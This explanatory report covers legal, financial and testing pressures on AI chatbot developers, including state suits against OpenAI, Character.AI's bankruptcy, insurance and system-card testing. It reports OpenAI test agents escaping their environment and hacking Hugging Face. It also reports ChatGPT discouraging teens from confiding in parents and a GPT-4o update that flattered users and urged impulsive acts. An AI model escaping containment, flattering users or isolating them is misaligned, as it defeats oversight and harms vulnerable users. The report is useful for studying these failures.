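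The states argue that OpenAI used its nonprofit origins, its pledge of computing power and its app's age ratings to create a false appearance of safety. They say that it meanwhile made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and keep talking. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities. The suits seek changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and some would also restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI shows that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

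OpenAI responded that its protections for young users were better than those of many other AI products, but conceded that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity. These figures don't address the allegation, which concerns a small number of teenagers who may talk to it for hours. The average would be 15 minutes if 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and 5% spent almost two hours.

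*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted that every state in the suit except Arizona has a Republican attorney general. The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, but more may follow. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* described a separate multistate inquiry into whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use and whether its safeguards work.

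### Claims about testing

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, saying it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws and telling it to preserve its records. The Iowa Attorney General's Office, which led the group, said the group had also demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show it could control them.

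Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November, fourteen months after praising the company. The case extends the deception claim to what a developer says about its pre-release work, though it does not involve chatbot conversations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

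An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Even if true, this is a weak defence to a deception claim unless the company also told the public about the problem. Barmann reports that the state wants damages, but the complaint's title mentions only civil penalties and court orders. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

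### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, monitor them after release and make money from users' attention. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It doesn't appear to have published its findings.

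In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic thought the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

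The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, which can last 20 years, and then seeks more than $50,000 for each breach. Most states can penalise the first violation, so they are the greater immediate financial threat to a developer. But an FTC order can require regular outside assessments, which could affect how the company tests every model it releases while the order lasts.

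### What the new laws require

Legislators have added duties that apply even to a company that has made no promises.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a published protocol on suicide and self-harm, and extra protections for minors | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater |
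| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | In stages since February 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce serious risks; some uses are illegal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for general-purpose models, and 7% or €35 million for banned uses, whichever is higher |
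| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software developers, must compensate people injured by defective products | Full compensation, without a cap in the directive |

SB 243 deals most directly with the conversations described in the private suits. The deployer must direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. If the deployer knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. The fixed $1,000 in damages helps people who can't put a figure on their loss, but they must still show that the breach injured them. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs", which probably includes ChatGPT, although OpenAI could dispute that. New York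 has had a similar law on companion chatbots since November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

SB 53 largely does not address suicide, slurs or bad medical advice. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A thousand unrelated conversations that each harmed one person would not qualify. Developers covered by SB 53 must usually report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the RAISE Act will shorten this to 72 hours. The fines are small for the companies they target, since a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

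SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes the deception claim a specific rule for AI. But the title page of California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack cites the older laws on unfair competition and nuisance. Those laws have no 50-casualty threshold, and an unfair competition claim can also rest on breaches of other laws.

In Europe, amendments to the AI Act agreed in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Most ordinary chatbots fall outside both categories. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must carry out adversarial testing (a form of red teaming) and report serious incidents. The Act also bans systems that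 exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a chatbot that manipulated a child.

The Product Liability Directive may do more for people injured by a chatbot. It counts software as a product, which settles for Europe a question still open in San Francisco. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, and a company can't escape liability through its terms of use. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects, a judge can presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. A developer that refuses to disclose relevant evidence also risks a presumption that its product was defective.

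But developers have one promising defence against claims over bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who suffered a toxic reaction after an Austrian newspaper column mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held under the previous directive that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble still states that information is not a product. Claimants will reply that a chatbot's advice is composed by software, which is a product and can be defective. European courts will have to choose between these views, but the first rulings are probably years away because the directive applies only to products placed on the market from 9 December.

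### Congress and the attempts to override state law

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The AI policy publication Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models, as the other two bills would. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, whom existing law protects poorly. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The GUARD Act, a separate Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors but does not appear to have become law.

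Opponents of state AI regulation have tried to block it through federal action. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. When the idea returned that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order also directed the FTC to explain when a state law that makes models alter truthful outputs would conflict with the federal ban on deception. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and this one exempted child safety from its proposed national law.

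Even a successful ban might not affect many of the suits against OpenAI, because they rely on consumer laws that apply to every business. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy group EPIC, stresses that no law exempts AI. A developer that lobbied successfully against SB 53 would therefore still have to be careful about what it told its customers.

### The incentive to say less

Deception claims could discourage companies from disclosing safety problems. Florida, for example, quotes the GPT-4 report's sentence about advice on crimes, which comes from a passage where OpenAI explained a weakness in its training and how it was trying to correct it. Florida also quotes OpenAI's 2025 post about the overly flattering update to GPT-4o, in which the company admitted that the model's answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI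 should have withdrawn the update without explaining why. Companies could also decide not to pledge computing power, so that they can't be accused of breaking the pledge.

A company that says nothing about a danger can still be liable, because the law also covers misleading omissions, and Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about dangers it knew of. This may discourage testing, since a company that doesn't test for a danger has less to disclose. Courts can reduce that incentive by asking what the company should have known, but they need some idea of which tests a careful developer would have run.

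Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if buyers assume unpublished results are bad, a seller with better than average results will publish them, and then the next best seller has to do the same. The argument depends on buyers noticing what is missing. Parents choosing a chatbot rarely compare safety reports, so a developer may lose few customers by publishing nothing.

Supporters of mandatory disclosure answer that companies should not have a choice. SB 53 forces large developers to publish their plans and protects good-faith statements about risk that were reasonable at the time. But a required plan can still be vague, and the fines may be too low. If publishing a candid test result would add $5 million to a developer's expected legal costs, withholding it and paying a single $1 million fine would be cheaper, unless regulators could count many violations or the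 omission led to a larger deception claim.

Current US disclosure laws also don't cover most of the harms in the suits against OpenAI. From July 2027, SB 243 will require deployers to report how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because the chatbot got better at spotting distress or because more of its users were in distress. It won't show how often the chatbot failed to recognize that a user was suicidal. Neither California law requires developers to publish the share of medical questions their models answer dangerously. OpenAI could stop publishing its own figures on such failures without breaking either law.

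## What the incidents have cost: solvency, insurance and investor disclosure

Companies rarely publish what a harmful output has cost them. A rougher measure is how often a public failure led a company to act. *RealHarm* reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 harmful conversations backed by credible evidence, such as a screenshot or a news report. The company made no operational change in 69% of cases (about 47), patched the system in 19% (13) and shut it down in 12% (8).

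Reputation was the main loss in most cases. Legal liability was the main loss in only about seven, and money in two, including the fall in Alphabet's share price after the Bard advertisement. The compilers counted each case once, under its most serious consequence for the business, so a scandal that also led to a modest legal bill appears only as a loss of reputation.

The collection probably omits the most expensive failures. The compilers needed all or much of the conversation, so a death can't appear if the chat log is under seal. They considered only text, which excludes Grok's images, and they published in 2025, before most of the suits against OpenAI. They also recorded only losses to the deployer, so an injury to a user counts only if it hurt the company as well. The compilers work for Giskard, which sells tools for testing AI systems and gains if failures look expensive. That makes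 the 69% figure more believable, since customers have less reason to buy if they learn that most companies carried on as before.

In a larger study, Popchanovska and colleagues started from 9,705 entries in three AI incident databases and used a language model to extract the reported responses from one press article per entry. About four in five of the entries they could classify included at least one of four kinds of response missing from an existing list of safety measures: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and denial.

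That seems to contradict *RealHarm* because the two studies counted different things. *RealHarm* recorded whether the deployer changed its system. Popchanovska and colleagues covered AI of every kind and included lawsuits, investigations and denials, all of which can leave the product unchanged. They also stress that they recorded press reports without checking whether a company kept its promise or whether the response worked.

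Neither study gives the financial cost of an incident. The best source for that is a company that has had to disclose its accounts to a court.

### Character.AI's accounts

Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quoted the chief executive, who blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs.

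The company's accounts do not support the conclusion that lawsuits destroyed it, although it had settled with several families earlier in the year. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists the financial figures that the news site 404 Media took from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The monthly averages for 2026 in this table are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

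| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| AI computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| AI computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| AI computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million on average |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million on average |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Overall loss, August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |
| Legal costs | Not published |

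The company's highest monthly revenue was only about half its average monthly spending on computing in 2025. By 2026 it had halved its computing bill by renting cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of building its own. Computing and salaries still came to about $9.5 million a month, $4.2 million more than its highest monthly revenue. Even without legal fees, the company would have been losing at least $50 million a year.

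The figures also give a rough upper limit on the company's legal fees. If the company lost $9 million in August and its revenue was at its peak of $5.3 million, it spent $14.3 million that month. Computing and salaries at their average level would make up $9.5 million of that, leaving about $4.8 million for everything else, including marketing, rent and legal fees. Legal fees were probably no more than about a third of the company's monthly costs, and perhaps far less. This estimate excludes whatever the company paid to settle with the families in January, because the terms are confidential.

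Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its bankruptcy was partly due to enormous legal costs, but admitted that the business was unsustainable even without them.

Lawsuits can also make a company lose customers and investors. If minors had brought in a tenth of Character.AI's peak revenue, banning them from open-ended chat would have cost it about $500,000 a month. The effect on investors was probably larger. Koebler argues that other AI companies have similar costs and survive because they can keep raising money or, like Google and Meta, pay for AI with advertising revenue. An investor who rescued Character.AI in 2026 would have had to cover losses of about $100 million a year and take on an unknown number of claims from injured users. Litigation probably made the company fail sooner and made a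 rescue harder, but it doesn't explain why the company needed one.

### The sale of the company

In 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters. A year later Disney offered $20 million for some of Character.AI's legal claims and a permanent licence to some of its intellectual property. Disney was the "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could still sell the app to another buyer.

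Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid of $10 million for the app. The company had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge accepted the bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

By then the states were fighting the terms of the sale. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions to protect users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the company's 48-page draft contract. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general filed a formal challenge, summarised in *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). The company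 planned to sell the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some chats were sexually explicit, and in others users had described suicidal thoughts to characters posing as therapists. The data also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the buyer would not have had to follow that policy and could have resold the data. The attorneys general also argued that the chatbot service appeared to break consumer protection laws. They complained that Character.AI had told bidders more about its safety failures and legal risks than it had told the court.

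Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Character.ai valued the bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million. The final terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, as the states had demanded. The accounts sold may still include those of children who gave a false age when they registered. The judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

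The chats that exposed Character.AI to lawsuits were also among the assets it could sell. If the states had succeeded in excluding all the chats from the sale, the app would probably have sold for less, leaving less money for the company's creditors, including anyone it had injured.

### What injured claimants can recover

The two winning bids total about $52 million, of which roughly $45 million appears to be cash. The company's debts exceeded $50 million when it filed, and that figure may not include injury claims that no court has valued.

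People with injury claims are also among the last to be paid. A bankrupt company first pays lenders who hold security over its assets, then the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers and the expense of running the business after the filing. If Character.AI kept losing money at August's rate until 31 December, when it expects to complete the sales, those losses alone would total $21 million to $24 million, about half the cash. To illustrate with invented numbers, if secured lenders and bankruptcy costs took $30 million of the $45 million, the other $15 million would go to people and companies owed $60 million, who would get 25 cents on the dollar. A family with a $6 million claim would receive $1.5 million.

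Claimants normally can't pursue the buyer for the unpaid part of their claims. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", so claimants would have a right to a share of the sale money but no claim against the app's new owner. Courts have made exceptions when the bankrupt company didn't tell people what they needed to know. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a similar sale by General Motors did not block some claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known about the defect and had not properly notified the car owners. A user whose injury is discovered years later might make the same argument about Character.AI.

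Families who received their settlement money early in 2026 are in a much better position than people who sue now. But newer claimants can still sue other defendants. A bankruptcy filing usually pauses suits only against the company that filed, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held in the Purdue Pharma opioid case that a bankruptcy plan can't release other parties from liability without the claimants' consent. Judge Conway's refusal to dismiss Google from the Garcia case is therefore more important, because Google may be the only defendant in such a suit able to pay a large award in full. States can also continue enforcement suits against a bankrupt company and obtain court orders, though they must claim any penalties through the bankruptcy court.

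### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a company has too little reason to take care, because it can't lose more than it owns:

E = p × min(L, A)

The company's expected payment is E = p × min(L, A), where p is the chance that it causes harm and is liable for it, and min(L, A) is the smaller of the damages, L, and the value of its assets, A.

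Suppose a company with assets of $45 million, about the cash that Character.AI's auction raised, has a 10% chance of causing $300 million of harm. An $8 million safeguard would cut that chance to 4%. (All the figures except the assets are invented.) The safeguard would prevent $18 million of expected harm, so society would gain more than it costs. But the company can lose no more than its assets, so the safeguard would save it only $2.7 million, or 6% of $45 million, and it would be better off financially without it. The company would need assets of at least $133 million for the safeguard to make financial sense.

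That calculation assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, if a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it removes the whole 10% risk of having to pay, so a company with just $80 million would buy it. Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but it can give a company with few assets less reason to be careful than negligence does.

Character.AI fits this model only in part. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, so its owners had a great deal to lose then, even if little of it was cash. That changed in August 2024 with the $2.7 billion Google deal, much of which went to buying out shareholders, according to press reports at the time. When Megan Garcia sued two months later, many of the people who had profited from the app had already been paid, and the company had lost its founders and was spending far more than it earned.

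Yet that company introduced most of its protections for minors after the deal, when the formula predicts it had the least reason to do so. Pressure from regulators may be one explanation, because a court order can shut down a product even if its owner has little money. The executives may also have wanted to protect children or their own careers, and the formula leaves out both motives.

Companies with less to lose are more likely to offer risky products. Google held its chatbot back partly to protect its brand, while a startup released one. Liability can similarly encourage a rich company to license its technology to a poor one that deals with the public. Lawmakers could make financial backers liable in some cases, or require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy insurance. None of these measures would fully cover a catastrophe, which could cost more than even the largest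 developer owns.

### How insurance could put a price on safety

Insurance replaces a small chance of a huge loss with a yearly premium. In a hypothetical example, a developer buys $100 million of cover, and the insurer expects to pay $4 million a year in claims. The insurer adds 30% for expenses and profit, making the premium $5.2 million. It inspects the developer's tests and age checks and decides that improvements would halve the expected claims. The premium would fall to $2.6 million, and the developer's finance department could compare the saving with the cost of the improvements. Fire insurers have long used the same approach to reward factories that install sprinklers.

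Compulsory insurance would also reduce the judgment-proof problem. A startup with $45 million in assets would have to pay a premium based on the full $100 million of cover, so it would face the cost of harm that exceeds its assets.

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Insurers counter this by making customers bear the first part of each loss, refusing to cover some risks, and inspecting customers. AI developers are difficult to inspect because they may replace their models several times a year, whereas a factory's sprinklers stay in place for decades. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices, since nearly all the large cases have ended in confidential settlements or are still in court.

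Many claims can also arrive together, which is a more serious difficulty for insurers. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million because of a chatbot. If the failures are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and lose money only when it fails, and then all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the $1 billion loss would ruin an insurer that had prepared for independent failures.

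California law also bars insurers from covering a company's wilful acts or punitive damages. The Raines accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, so if they proved it, the company might have to pay out of its own funds. The rule preserves companies' financial reason to avoid the worst behaviour. The lack of cover would hardly matter to the Raines, because OpenAI is rich, but it could leave the victims of a bankrupt startup with nothing.

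### Exclusions and specialist policies

For years, ordinary business liability policies did not mention AI, and companies could argue that they covered a chatbot's mistakes by default. Insurers have started seeking to exclude AI explicitly. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of the technology. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI.

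Such clauses matter most to deployers. A charity like NEDA, which offered a chatbot it had not built, might discover only after a scandal that its insurance policy excludes the claim. If the charity reads the clause in time, it may drop the chatbot or demand that its supplier accept the liability. Either decision would put some pressure on developers, although no insurer would have assessed the chatbot's safety.

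Specialist insurers assess AI systems and sell cover for their failures. Armilla, a Canadian startup, began selling chatbot cover through underwriters at the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It tests a system first and pays if the system later performs worse than expected. In a Financial Times example, a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could trigger a payment. Such a policy would not cover errors made at the expected rate, so Air Canada could have claimed for Jake Moffatt's refund only if its chatbot had performed worse than expected. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits against a safety standard that it helped to write.

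Insurance is harder to find for the largest developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even the full $300 million would provide only about $9 million for each of the 33 lawsuits in the coordinated San Francisco proceeding, not counting any claims by states. Policies usually renew every year, so the amount may have changed since then.

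According to the same report, OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money or creating a captive, an insurance company it would own. A captive can spread a loss over several years, but OpenAI's shareholders would still bear it. A captive would also do little to improve safety, because it lacks the main advantage of an outside insurer, which can refuse a customer whose precautions are poor. Insurance therefore seems to reward safety mostly among small deployers, while the companies that train the most widely used models largely bear their own risks.

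### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded companies in the United States must describe the main risks of investing in them. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies had disclosed a material AI risk that year, up from 12% in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern. The increase coincided with the spread of chatbots, but companies also copy one another's wording, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much the danger grew.

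These warnings are a poor guide to probability because companies have a legal incentive to disclose even unlikely risks. If an offering document leaves out an important risk and the shares later fall, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A warning costs almost nothing. If a paragraph about harmful outputs cost $5,000 in lawyers' time and protected the company from a $50 million claim, it would be worth including for any risk more likely than 1 in 10,000. An investor could therefore find a one-in-five risk described in much the same language as a one-in-5,000 risk.

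Anthropic, whose share-offering document is dated 26 October 2026, said that month that the FTC's investigation could prove costly. That is true of almost any investigation, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic's managers expect a small legal bill or years of outside supervision. Microsoft was similarly vague in 2018, two years after Tay, when it told investors that flawed algorithms or biased data might harm its reputation and expose it to legal liability, a warning too general to help shareholders predict Sydney.

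Risk disclosures contain some information. A 2014 study by the accounting researcher John Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors took the disclosures into account. The most useful statements are usually about things that have already happened, because a company can't safely present those as possibilities. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that someone might misuse its data when it knew someone already had. SpaceX filed its offering document months after the Grok scandal, so it could hardly have described sexualised images of real people as a hypothetical risk.

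Frank warnings to investors can also help people who sue over a chatbot. A developer that lists self-harm or dangerous medical advice among its risks can't easily claim later that such harms were unforeseeable. A state bringing a deception claim could compare what the company told investors about the product with what it told parents.

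## How expected costs shape safety work before release

The costs reported in court filings and share-offering documents make a chatbot safer only if the developer considers them before release. Developers describe part of their release decisions in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to explain how they tested it.

### From usage policy to launch

A release decision starts from a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model. Testers then check how the model handles requests that violate the policy. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Some are clearly harmful, and others are harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which show whether the model refuses too much. Anthropic also tests whole conversations, in which another Claude model plays an imaginary user. Anthropic's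 policy experts describe that user's personality, aims and tactics, and Fable 5.1 passes only if it responds appropriately throughout.

Anthropic tested the bare model, which other companies can build into their products. It also tested the model on claude.ai, its chat service for adults, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Bare model | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
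| Safe answers to harmful requests, all areas | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Safe answers, child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Appropriate conversations, child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Safe answers, suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% |
| Appropriate conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Safe answers, disordered eating | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Harmless requests refused, all areas | 0% | 0.34% |

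The system prompt cut harmful answers to single requests by about 91%, from 5.33% to 0.47%. It made the largest difference in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without the prompt, the model scored 60% on these conversations, and an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, scored 54%. The difference could be chance, because the 60% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, which is consistent with a test of about 50 conversations. Some failings were subtle. For example, policy experts saw the model acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, while still discouraging it and directing the user to human help.

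Before launch, Anthropic added instructions to the claude.ai prompt that steer Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even if the user says it is. It says this partly solved the problem. Anthropic had earlier used the same quick remedy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When it released those models, it reported that they had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the prompt had largely fixed this.

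The prompt protects only people who use claude.ai. A company that builds on the model without it has to write its own safety instructions, as Anthropic encourages. The tests also left out Anthropic's other live safeguards, so the real difference may be smaller. But Anthropic probably has the strongest financial reason to fix the version it deploys itself, because an injured user of claude.ai would have nobody else to sue.

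For the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead chose difficult examples from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use, but they make it easier to see whether a new model has improved. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tests concern self-harm or violence in conversations where no single message shows what the user intends. Others check the stricter rules for users under 18 on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, age-restricted goods, and dangerous challenges. Several of these subjects also appear in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

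The developer then has to decide whether the results are good enough. Anthropic doesn't state a pass mark for its self-harm tests. It does set thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone develop a new biological weapon, and outside testers contribute to its launch decisions on the gravest risks. The company uses judgement even for catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Anthropic's next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the assessments "a function of vibes" but thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

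A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's use even among its own staff, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Anthropic gives everyone one version of its strongest model and gives vetted organisations another with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. It kept this arrangement in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both companies designed these stages mainly for risks more serious than slurs or bad medical advice.

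### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem began in post-training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

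The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

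An A/B test can easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people try an update that harms one user in 50,000. The test would include two harmed users, and neither might complain, since a user may well press thumbs-up after a chatbot encourages a bad decision. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the same update would harm 10,000 of them. The managers who approved the launch knew how much users liked the model but had not measured its potential costs.

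By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in users' reactions. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a launch, even when user metrics look good. No family had yet sued over a suicide linked to ChatGPT, so the company made these promises in response to publicity and its own findings.

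On 3 October, less than six weeks after the Raine family sued, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. It compared the versions from before and after on new tests it had created for emotional reliance and mental health. On prompts about psychosis, the earlier version, which the public had already been using, followed the company's rules in 27% of its answers, and the updated one did in 92%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported. The lawsuit may have hastened this work but didn't start it. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was already developing better benchmarks when it launched GPT-5, before the suit.

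### OpenAI's plans for adult content

OpenAI has changed its mind several times about sexual content for adults. In May 2024 it published draft rules for its models and said it was exploring whether to allow such material in suitable settings. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and promised to allow erotica for verified adults from December.

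The change in December was only partial. According to Mashable's *OpenAI says new model GPT-5.2 is safer for mental health* (2025), GPT-5.2 refused fewer requests for mature content, especially sexualised text, apparently without affecting users OpenAI knew to be underage. The company postponed the promised adult mode to early 2026, then again. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

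The plan depended on telling adults from children. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, a service with a million users under 18 would open its adult mode to 120,000 of them. OpenAI would risk lawsuits like those companion apps had already faced, and possibly criminal charges for sending obscene material to children. OpenAI attributed the delay to more urgent work on its products, so the expected legal costs may have been only part of the reason.

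### How liability rules reward care

The legal part of a developer's expected costs depends on what courts would make it pay for. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand set out a rule for negligence while deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard:

B < PL

A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden was smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a court should compare the burden of each with the expected harm it would prevent.

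In this invented example, a developer chooses how thoroughly to test a chatbot for a year.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Standard | $3 million | $8 million | $11 million |
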